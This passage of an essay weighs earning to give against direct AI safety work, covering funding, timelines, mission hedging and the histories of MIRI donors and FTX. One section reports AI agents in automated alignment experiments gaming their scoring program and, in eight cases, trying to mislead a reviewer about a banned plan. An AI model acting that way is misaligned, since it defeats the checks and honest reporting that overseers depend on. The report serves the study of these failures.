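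At around the same time, Coefficient Giving was complaining of a shortage of people. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, its staff wrote that most activities that would help had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. A 2025 comment, *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, also described a shortage of founders and researchers, but added that there were still much better places to donate than the ones on its list. These claims are compatible with the appeal for donors, because a field can lack someone to start a project in one country and the right kind of donor for an existing project in another.

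By 2026 the shortage of people had become more pressing than the shortage of money. In August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025 and nearly forty times what the whole field spent in 2017. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and took 12 days to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute. It said staff time was the main thing stopping it from doing more. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by its staff, explains that seeking out founders for missing projects takes far more work per dollar than judging applications, and that they closed one open call for proposals to make time for it.

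This weakens the case for an ordinary donation. If a gift merely replaces Coefficient Giving's money, Coefficient Giving keeps that money, and it already has more than its staff can spend well. According to a post on the EA Forum, Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so more money may be coming. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for the best people, which raises C. If a researcher of the same quality costs $500,000, the engineer's $150,000 adds only 0.15 of a year.

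Individual donors can do a lot of good by funding work that Coefficient Giving can't, such as a group that has to be independent of it or a project too small for its grantmakers to spend a week on. Donors would have to do some of the grantmaking themselves to find this work, and in 2026 good judgement about grants seems scarcer than money. Someone who has that judgement might do more good by joining a foundation than by earning money to give to one.

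### Research done by AI systems

So far, donors have had to pay people to do safety research. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether donors could buy some of it directly, by paying for computing time.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first experiment, which took place in the spring. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's guidance, much as humans might one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker model. After five more days, the AI agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. But the agents' best method made no statistically significant difference when the team tried it on one of Anthropic's production models.

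*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger experiment in August. It covered ten ways in which AI models misbehave, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with users' false beliefs, or answering disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each one for up to 48 hours.

Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and submitted its code to a monitoring program. If the code passed, the agent trained a small, freely available model on one chip for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the misbehaviour, and the agent posted the result and started again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model to generate training data. The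 scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on each of the ten problems, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also helped on a test that the agents did not know about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

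For comparison, Chen and his co-workers recruited 28people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to design a method, and together they covered seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, though the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

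Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The agents could test an idea and try another if it failed, while the humans had to submit theirs untested. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and more reason to try hard, might have done better than these 28 people.

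Agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid its human researchers. For $150,000 the engineer could buy 1,000 hours of a researcher's time or 37,500 agent hours. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost at most $960. That excludes the cost of the chips used to train the models and of choosing and checking the tests, but even several times $960 is small compared with a researcher's salary.

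This doesn't make the engineer's donation much more valuable. If an attempt on one of these problems costs a few thousand dollars, any serious safety group can already afford it. A large donation would help only if the group wanted to run a great many attempts or expensive ones. After the spring experiment, Anthropic's team suggested that the hard part of safety research might become checking results rather than coming up with ideas. A group still needs skilled people to check results.

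Checking is already necessary, since the August team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The team caught these partly because the agents' written reasoning tended to reveal what they were doing, which may not be true of future models.

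The team also chose problems for which good public tests already existed. Much safety research has no such tests. For example, nobody has a reliable way to check an argument that a superhuman system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs working on such problems could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next system safe.

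In that case q would be negative, and buying more research would make things worse. Yudkowsky has the same worry about human researchers. In an April 2026 comment on Hazem's post, he wrote that even nonsense does harm because it takes up attention, and that the hard part is "having the sign end up positive". If he is right, a donor who can't tell good safety research from bad should first pay for someone who can.

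## Working on safety now or earning first

The third premise is that there is no time to earn first. Yudkowsky based it on a forecast, and admitted in 2002 that a later date would have made starting a company more attractive. The premise is a much stronger objection to giving later than to giving now. If the engineer gives part of his salary to a safety group every month, he pays for research this month. If he saves for ten years first, or starts a company that pays him nothing until it is sold, he needs to have the money before the danger arrives, while there is still something useful to fund.

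### Building up resources first

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people worried about existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, should leave much of the detailed research until later. His essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, describes five effects that make an hour's work worth more or less depending on when someone does it.

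Only one of these considerations, nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see distant threats poorly, so they often prepare for the wrong thing. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then discover that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that other researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have been working on regulation.

The other four favour starting early, though mostly on things other than research:

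- Course setting means working out which direction a field should take. If it is heading the wrong way, turning it around sooner saves more effort.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Someone who gets a degree at twenty has longer to use it than someone who gets it at fifty.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can grow faster, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred later ones, until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined.
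- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. It is a reason to start some research early, but Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an hour spent on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. These guesses favour outside work, because money is useful whatever the important last steps turn out to be. On this view, a young person who went into finance in 2014 to save money was doing things in a sensible order.

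Commenters on the EA Forum's copy of the essay gave reasons to do more research straight away. Good research attracts researchers, one wrote, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it. People also lose interest, and movements break up. Ord later added a reason that a colleague had pointed out to him. Nobody knows when the danger will come, and if it comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so one more person's research will count for more.

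His argument also depended on having plenty of time. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. He expected the best career advice to change over that time, first favoring building a movement, then accumulating money and other flexible resources, and finally specialist technical work. Anyone who uses his argument in 2026 has to decide which of these stages the field has reached.

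### What a dollar loses by waiting

A simple formula shows what the decision depends on. Compared with a dollar given now, a dollar that someone invests for T years and then gives is worth:

exp((g − d − h)T)

Here exp is the exponential function, which describes continuous growth. The yearly return is g, d is the yearly fall in what a dollar achieves for safety, and h is the yearly chance that the owner loses the money or changes their mind about giving it to safety work.

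As an illustration, suppose a donor waits five years, with d at 20% and h at 5%. If the money earns 7% a year, roughly what a share index might return, each dollar does as much as 41 cents given today. If it earns 40%, each dollar does as much as $2.12. The donor breaks even at 25%, the sum of d and h. The formula compounds continuously, so its 40% is equivalent to growth of 49% a year, and an ordinary annual return of 40% gives only $1.54. Some start-up founders and early holders of AI shares have earned more than that, but a donor can't ensure the same result when choosing an investment.

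Suppose the engineer can give $150,000 a year for ten years. With d at 20%, giving the money as he earns it does as much good as giving about $650,000 today. Investing it at 7% and giving everything at the end does as much good as giving about $225,000 today. Waiting reduces his impact by about two-thirds, which is a strong reason to give as he earns, but it doesn't show that he should have left finance.

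Someone choosing between finance and a safety job needs to know why donations to AI safety are losing value. Part of the decline comes from the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the money does. That chance reduces the value of a year of research in 2032 as much as the value of a donation in 2032, so it doesn't affect the comparison for someone who gives as they earn. The rest of the decline comes from other donors funding the best projects, which leaves the next best for new donations. This doesn't make the person's own research less valuable, and may make it more valuable, because those donors need researchers to fund.

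### How soon AI might arrive

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. Ord's median forecast for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought it was probably a decade away.

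Others expect it sooner. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expects slower progress, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

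Ord thinks people should stop picking a side in this argument. The experts disagree with one another, and most are very unsure themselves, so a sensible forecast has to cover everything from next year to several decades from now. He compares a minister who plans only for the date he favours to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

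These forecasts give a rough estimate of the risk that money comes too late. Ord's one in five chance over five years is about 4.5% a year. Kokotajlo gives a 63% chance that AI will reach the level he describes by January 2033, which is about 15% a year. If a dollar is useless once such AI arrives, which is probably too pessimistic, Kokotajlo's forecast would account for most of the 20% in the example and Ord's for less than a quarter of it. If the engineer saves until 2036 before giving, the gift has slightly less than an even chance of coming too late on Ord's forecast and roughly a three in four chance on Kokotajlo's.

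A long project can be worth starting even if AI may arrive before it finishes. Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. A one in five chance of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value, so he no longer assumes there isn't time for one. Someone's best option is also often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should still choose it about half the time, and he thinks people working on AI risk undervalue such projects.

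Ord includes founding a company in his list of slow projects, but the successes he describes all served a cause directly. They include his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. A founder who plans to donate her profits faces the same risk of being late, as well as the risks that her company fails or that she becomes less generous. Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now worth more. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of being late.

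### Giving before other donors arrive

For people who earn first and donate later, an influx of money from other donors may be a bigger problem than the delay itself. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a donor who usually gives away half his income, considered drawing on his savings to give more. Many of Anthropic's staff shared his outlook and might soon be able to sell their shares, and he thought his own money would do much more good before they began donating.

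He imagined having $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, which would receive $1 million from other people that year and $10 million the next. If he split his money evenly between the two years, the charity would get $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving it all in the first year would raise that year's funding by 9% and lower the second year's by only 1%. He also knew from running a biosecurity project that projects take time to grow, so an early gift could prepare a charity to use the larger sums well. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder discovered it.

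This is an argument against saving, and also weakens the case for a long career of giving. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, a dollar in the second year of Kaufman's example does roughly a tenth as much as one in the first. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. By the same rule, an extra dollar lost five-sixths of its value in those two years, so d was about 90% a year. That is probably too high, because there were also more good projects to fund by 2026, but even half that rate would far exceed almost any return on investment.

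Several people who replied to Kaufman doubted that the money would come, at least soon. One had seen few people under forty give away millions after a windfall, and expected many of Anthropic's staff to find reasons to keep theirs. Others pointed out that young, unprofitable companies often fail, and that the effective altruism movement had already relied too heavily on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Another thought that large funders should have anticipated the money and spent more before it arrived, so that the value of a dollar would vary less from year to year.

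Even generous staff at AI companies may not be able to give quickly, because they may have to wait out lock-up periods or sell their shares on a fixed schedule, as Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, notes in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026). He still expects AI safety to be "extremely well-funded next year". Someone who had savings in 2025 and wanted to give them to a safety group probably did well to follow Kaufman. The engineer is twenty-five and has hardly any savings to give early, so most of his giving will have to compete with the AI staff's donations.

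### How fast the whole field should spend

Kaufman was deciding about his own savings, whereas *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines how quickly all the donors together should spend. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

Their model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns. For example, doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much progress. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades by half in about 2.8 years. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so the first few efforts achieve little, the next ones achieve a lot, and further ones add little again. The model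 finds the spending plan that gives AGI the best chance of going well, allowing for uncertainty about when it will arrive.

The best plan depends mainly on when AGI is likely to come and how hard it is to make safe. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
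|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer thought donors were then spending at most 3% of their money a year. They estimated that the best plan was 1.5% to 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year, with the biggest gains when AGI was likely to come soon. Even under the fastest plan, donors keep about two-thirds of their money in a given year, because spending it all at once would bring diminishing returns.

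The numbers deserve little trust. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". For one input, he guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. The model also leaves out research that other people pay for, which its designers considered its biggest weakness. More than half of the wealth behind their estimate of available money was Bankman-Fried's, which disappeared a few weeks after they published. Their tests suggest that a poorer funder should spend more slowly.

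An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety*, recommends spending much more slowly, at only about 3% a year, even when AGI is likely within a few decades. A big difference is that the earlier model treats money left over after AGI as valuable, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well.

A small donor should give his whole donation budget now if the field as a whole is spending too slowly, since every dollar he saves adds to the problem, and save all of it if the field is spending too fast. He therefore can't copy the funder's plan on a smaller scale. Under Cook and Corlouer's model, the right choice in 2022 was to give. Coefficient Giving has since sped up its spending a great deal, but the AI fortunes that might pay for safety work have also grown, so it is hard to say whether the field is now spending too slowly or too fast.

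### Investing in AI companies

Some donors hope that the right investment can make waiting worthwhile. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argues that a charitable endowment may do more good by investing in the companies it opposes, a strategy she calls mission hedging. A climate charity that owns oil shares, for instance, would have more money in the years when people burn more oil.

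A donor focused on AI safety can hold shares that rise when AI advances quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. A donor with $100 in cash expects to do 200 units of good. If she instead buys AI shares that will be worth $150 after fast progress and $50 after slow progress, she still expects to have $100, but she expects to do 250 units of good because she has more money when each dollar does more good.

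The gain disappears if money is more useful when progress is slow. If the 3 and the 1 are swapped, she can expect only 150 units of good from the shares and still 200 from the cash. Money could easily be more useful in that case, because fast progress leaves less time to spend it and makes other donors rich as well. A commenter on the EA Forum estimated that mission hedging was worth an extra 2% a year if money was ten times as useful when AI came soon. Another assumed a worse return on AI shares and got a loss of 1.1% a year, or a gain equal to 24% a year if money was a hundred times as useful. He was only about 60% confident that his sums were correct.

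The shares also have to rise at the right time. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure* argues that safety groups will need money most if AI is going badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to crash. The post acknowledges the usual reply that a crash would more likely mean AI had turned out to matter less than people expected. Both seem possible. An accident that led governments to restrict AI could make the shares fall just when safety researchers were most in demand. There is also little evidence that shares track progress closely. Across American industries between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns was only about 0.2.

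The engineer has another reason to hold something other than AI shares. *AI stocks could crash* points out that many safety donors' wealth already rises and falls with AI shares, since Good Ventures appears to have kept an investment in Meta and others own part of Anthropic. Semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026, according to Lewars. If AI shares fell much further, the field would lose a lot of its funding, and a donor with money elsewhere could do an unusual amount of good. Even an ordinary index fund would leave the engineer quite exposed, because nearly 30% of an S&P 500 fund is in AI developers and their suppliers, according to *Investing in light of AI risk*.

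Many people also object that it is wrong to fund the companies causing the danger. A reply in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* is that buying shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, while venture capital funds the company's growth. On that view, a few AI shares in a pension do little harm, but an early investment in an AI start-up might do a lot.

### Earning before wages disappear

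Some people think AI makes earning more urgent. In 2025 a military officer argued on the EA Forum that AI would greatly reduce the number of office jobs by 2030, after which people who owned little would have no way to become rich. Meanwhile, he thought, shares in the right companies might rise sharply. He believed he could get a finance job paying £250,000 a year, and asked whether he should take it, invest, and give later. He made an exception for anyone with a clear path into AI safety work.

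The first reply was that if he was right about AI, people had five to ten years to make it go well, and should spend that time donating to AI safety and working on it. Another commenter calculated that under British tax rules he could give away about £185,000 of his salary each year and live on £45,000. He could therefore take the finance job and start donating right away.

Nottingham draws the opposite lesson from the same forecast. A programmer in London who plans to give away $1 million over her career may donate for only two to six years before AI takes her job, giving less than $100,000 to $300,000 in all. Nottingham thinks she would do better to make bigger bets or develop skills that AI won't replace. This is a good objection to planning on forty years of steady gifts, but AI that can replace her at a software company can probably also do much of a junior safety researcher's job, so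 both careers might be short. A commenter who wasn't convinced that AI would arrive so soon added that the programmer could fund other people's AI safety careers in the meantime.

Whether to save depends partly on what money will be worth after AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that money will matter more than ever. Once AI does all the work, nobody can get rich through talent or effort. Everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so the gap between rich and poor will persist, perhaps for ever. Money will also buy results more easily than it does now, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they like.

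Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, doubts that this would last. AI might kill everyone, or voters might be more willing to tax enormous fortunes once the economy no longer needs their owners, which he considers pretty likely. Even if wealth did freeze, he can't think of much better advice than to get rich in the normal way and buy index funds. He warns against betting everything on AI companies, since the computing revolution didn't enrich IBM.

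Others expect money to become useless. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that a well-designed superintelligence would allocate resources better than any market, regardless of what people had owned before. The commenter concluded that any money not spent on making AI go well while it still had value would be wasted. Another commenter replied that somebody will have to decide what the AI is for, and that the rich usually have more say in such decisions.

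Much of this dispute matters little for AI safety, because money can't undo a catastrophe, however much it can buy after AGI, and if AGI has gone well then most of the danger has passed. Savings could still help shortly before AGI, when donors might pay AI systems to do a lot of research quickly. Cook and Corlouer considered a funder who learns six months ahead that AGI is coming and spends a tenth of its money in that time. The warning made the funder's plan 36% more effective, but it also meant the funder did best by spending faster beforehand, so it isn't much of a reason to save. The officer was mainly worried about people who would lose their incomes, and his plan to invest first might be a good way to help them while doing very little to make AI safe.

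## What fortunes made elsewhere have paid for

The fourth premise is that the venture will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Reason agreed on this in 2002, and later research on founders suggests they were right. Yet people who made fortunes outside AI have paid for most of the safety work that donors have funded. This is possible because one very successful founder can make more money than hundreds of unsuccessful ones lose.

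Anyone thinking of copying these donors needs to know why they wanted the money. If someone built a company in order to fund safety research and then funded it, the plan has worked at least once. A gift from someone who got rich before hearing about AI shows that the field can use a fortune, but not that someone already worried about AI can make one.

### The couple who paid Yudkowsky

In January 2002, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians list to avoid anything that did not directly advance a long-term goal, other people's money let him live that way. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins had founded the Singularity Institute with him in July 2000. They paid him a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and gave him a rent-free home on property they owned. Yudkowsky (2002) described this support in November 2002, in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, and guessed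 that replacing it would take about $32,000 a year. At that rate, supporting him from the institute's founding until then would have cost less than $75,000.

At first this money wasn't meant for safety research. In September 2000 Atkins quoted a message in which Yudkowsky wrote, "We're here to build the superintelligence." But by June 2001 Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to work out how an AI could keep humane goals while redesigning itself. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* includes it among the key early texts on AI safety.

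The Atkinses stopped paying in November 2002 because of their own financial troubles. Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings and then, if nobody else came forward, to find a job that left him enough energy for some of the work. He said that would be a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time. An earlier donor covered four months and the institute survived, but Yudkowsky had come close to needing the kind of job he had argued against ten months before.

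Atkins may have cared about superhuman AI while he was making his money, but there is no sign that he was making it for that reason. He and Yudkowsky had both been on the Extropians list for several years before founding the institute, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of an early Wikipedia article.

### Donors who were already rich

The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known later donors had all either made their money or founded the projects that would make it before their first known gifts.

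| Donor | Source of wealth | First known gift | Total given to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002 | 2005–06 | over $1.6 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 | by early 2011 | $1.6 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook, which started in 2004 | 2016 | $15.9 million, through Open Philanthropy |
| Vitalik Buterin | the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which started in 2015 | 2017 | $5.4 million |

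Thiel's total comes from Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which is a weak source, though MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation among its largest donors. The other totals come from MIRI's *Top Contributors* and include matching funds that the gifts attracted. Tallinn's share is larger than it looks because he has also been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave another $3.4 million.

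Thiel began by matching other people's donations, up to $100,000. In 2007 he gave $125,000 and two other donors gave $198,000 between them, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the institute's tax filings. The writer had expected many small gifts from enthusiasts but found that a few large donors supplied most of the money.

Research was cheap by today's standards. In February 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011) that it paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and another researcher, Anna Salamon, $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. Tallinn's $1.6 million would have paid Yudkowsky's salary for 20 years.

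Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn first became worried about AI as an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. But in 2011 he told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention (Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, edited transcript). His own account is probably the better one, since he gave it nine years earlier. If so, the institute gained a major donor by working on AI risk and talking about it. Yudkowsky might have raised less money if he had spent those years running a software company.

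Karnofsky thought the institute should be selling something. He argued that if its researchers really understood intelligence, they should be able to produce useful speech recognition or translation software along the way. He said this would bring in money and prestige, and would also show whether the researchers were any good. Tallinn, who had made his fortune from software, replied that this was like insisting that a cure for a terminal disease have some other use. He thought the tactic made sense for a commercial AI start-up. Karnofsky's point about testing the researchers is the hardest to dismiss, because a donor who can't judge research can still see whether a product works.

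At the time, Karnofsky wasn't convinced that the institute's research would help. He compared its staff to people trying to defuse a bomb without knowing anything about bombs. He later ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advised Moskovitz and Tuna on their giving. It awarded MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. Moskovitz gave another $10 million in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). His Facebook shares have probably paid for more AI safety work than any other fortune, but he helped found Facebook as a student, long before he gave money to reduce AI risk.

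Cryptocurrency made several other donors rich, including Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currencies and gave MIRI about $770,000, and a few anonymous investors in Ethereum. Longterm Wiki reports that Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. The largest cryptocurrency gift went to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. Politico reported in 2024 that Buterin had given it coins worth about $660 million in 2021. The creators of a joke currency had sent him the coins without asking, so he hadn't set out to earn that money.

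Ordinary salaries have paid for some of the work too. In the winter of 2010–11, Tallinn and another entrepreneur, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. In the comments on the announcement, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, one reader reported sending a cheque for $13,200, a student reported giving $100, and someone with a secure, well-paid job reported giving his whole bank balance of $2,700. The fourth premise hardly applies to people on a salary, but they can't give as much as the rich. MIRI's small donors gave $1.8 million in its 2025 fundraiser, less than a fifth of what Moskovitz then gave on his own.

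### Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

Outside the AI industry, Bankman-Fried is the clearest case of someone who set out to make a fortune for causes like this one and appeared to succeed. In 2012 he was a physics student who wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill met him for lunch and suggested he could do more good by earning to give. He joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his pay. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade. By late 2021 he seemed to be worth more than $20 billion.

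The FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill helped advise, opened in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an EA Forum post, estimates that the fund awarded $150 million to $200 million before it closed. Some of the larger grants went to bioscience companies with no clear connection to effective altruism.

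So much money caused problems even while it was available. In April 2022 another forum post complained that people were boasting online about winning grants by pretending to care about the cause. One programme was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. Grantmakers who have to spend quickly have less time to judge who is sincere.

Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried was using FTX customers' deposits to cover Alameda's debts and to pay for investments, political donations and property. In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet made customers doubt that Alameda was sound. They rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX was about $8 billion short. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

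The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because they expected to be paid.

Groups that had already received their money also risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can often demand the return of gifts it made while insolvent, which is called clawback. Some organisations gave money back without waiting for a lawsuit. The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, returned $1.25 million, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also returned funds. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $27 million. A gift that a charity may have to return is worth less than its face value, and if the charity has already spent the money, it can end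 up worse off than if it had received nothing.

Another commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought things might have gone better if the movement had saved much of the FTX money. This seems doubtful, because the bankruptcy estate could have reclaimed unspent grants more easily than spent ones.

Grantees probably did some useful research with the money before the collapse, but that doesn't make the plan a success, because the money was partly stolen from customers who had not agreed to fund anything. In 2024 a court approved repaying nearly all of those customers more than their accounts had held in November 2022, helped by FTX's sale of its stake in Anthropic. By then they had gone nearly two years without their money and had missed a large rise in the price of the coins they thought they owned.

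### What founders receive on average

The best-known figures on founders' returns come from *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), by the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward. They calculated how much founders of American venture-backed companies received when their companies went public or were sold, over a period of about twenty years. Almost three-quarters received nothing. A few received more than $1 billion, and the average was $5.8 million.

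This supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about the typical outcome. But the average is more than twice the $2.4 million expected value in the example given with the five premises, where an invented founder had a one in twenty chance of $48 million.

Suppose a researcher spends five years building a company, with expected earnings of $5.8 million. If she gives away half, her expected donation of $2.9 million would pay for 11.6 years of research at $250,000 a year. If the people she funds are half as good as she is, that is worth 5.8 years of her own work. If she took a safety job for those five years instead, and the next candidate would have done half as well, she would add 2.5 years. On these assumptions the company is a much better choice, even though she will probably have nothing to give.

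The company's advantage could easily disappear. If donations lose value 20% a year faster than research does, waiting five years cuts the company's contribution from 5.8 years to 1.9. Hall and Woodward counted only founders who had already persuaded venture capitalists to invest, which most people who start companies never do. If she has a 50% chance of raising venture money and makes nothing without it, the 5.8 years falls to 2.9 before any loss from waiting. With both corrections, the contribution is just under one year, and she should take the job.

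### When a donor should care about the average

For most people, the average payoff is a poor way to judge a career. Someone with $100,000 might have to choose between another $1 million for certain and a one-in-ten chance of $20 million. The gamble pays $2 million on average, but the first million would change her life far more than the twentieth, so she should probably take the certain money. If each doubling of her wealth improves her life by the same amount, the gamble is worth only about $70,000 to her. Hall and Woodward found something similar for real founders, whose prospects would be worth only slightly more than nothing to someone with a fairly ordinary dislike of risk.

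Carl Shulman's *Salary or startup?* (2012), written for 80,000 Hours, argued that people who plan to give their money away should be more willing to take such risks. A person soon runs out of important things to buy for herself, but a large cause can put far more money to good use. If $20 million does almost 20 times as much good as $1 million, a donor should take the gamble. Economists call this risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble only by its average outcome.

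How far to follow Shulman's advice depends on how much money the cause already has. Suppose each doubling of its budget does an equal amount of good. The one in ten chance of $20 million is then almost twice as good as a certain $1 million for a field that already spends $1 billion a year, but less than half as good for an organisation with a budget of $1 million. So the Singularity Institute should have preferred a donor with a steady salary in 2002, while Coefficient Giving can be much less cautious.

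Shulman's reasoning also works better when donors' gambles are independent. If a hundred people start unrelated companies, the field can count on a few successes, but if they all buy Ethereum, it gets a great deal of money in some years and very little in others. Something like this has already happened with cryptocurrency donations to MIRI, which surged in 2017 and again in 2021, and by 2022 the field was also counting on money from Bankman-Fried. A donor's bet is worth less if it would make her rich only when the field already had plenty of money.

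Losing can also leave a donor unable to give again. After the reader with the secure job gave his whole bank balance to the Singularity Institute, another commenter defended the risk by estimating a 97% chance that nothing would go wrong, in which case the gift was worth 27 units of good, and a 3% chance that the donor would lose his job and suffer a loss of 300 units. That averages out at about 17 units, compared with about 1 for keeping the money. A third commenter objected that eviction and ruined credit could be far worse and could prevent much larger gifts later, and recommended building up an emergency fund first. The donor had investments, good insurance and relatives who could help, so he risked much less than someone with only a salary.

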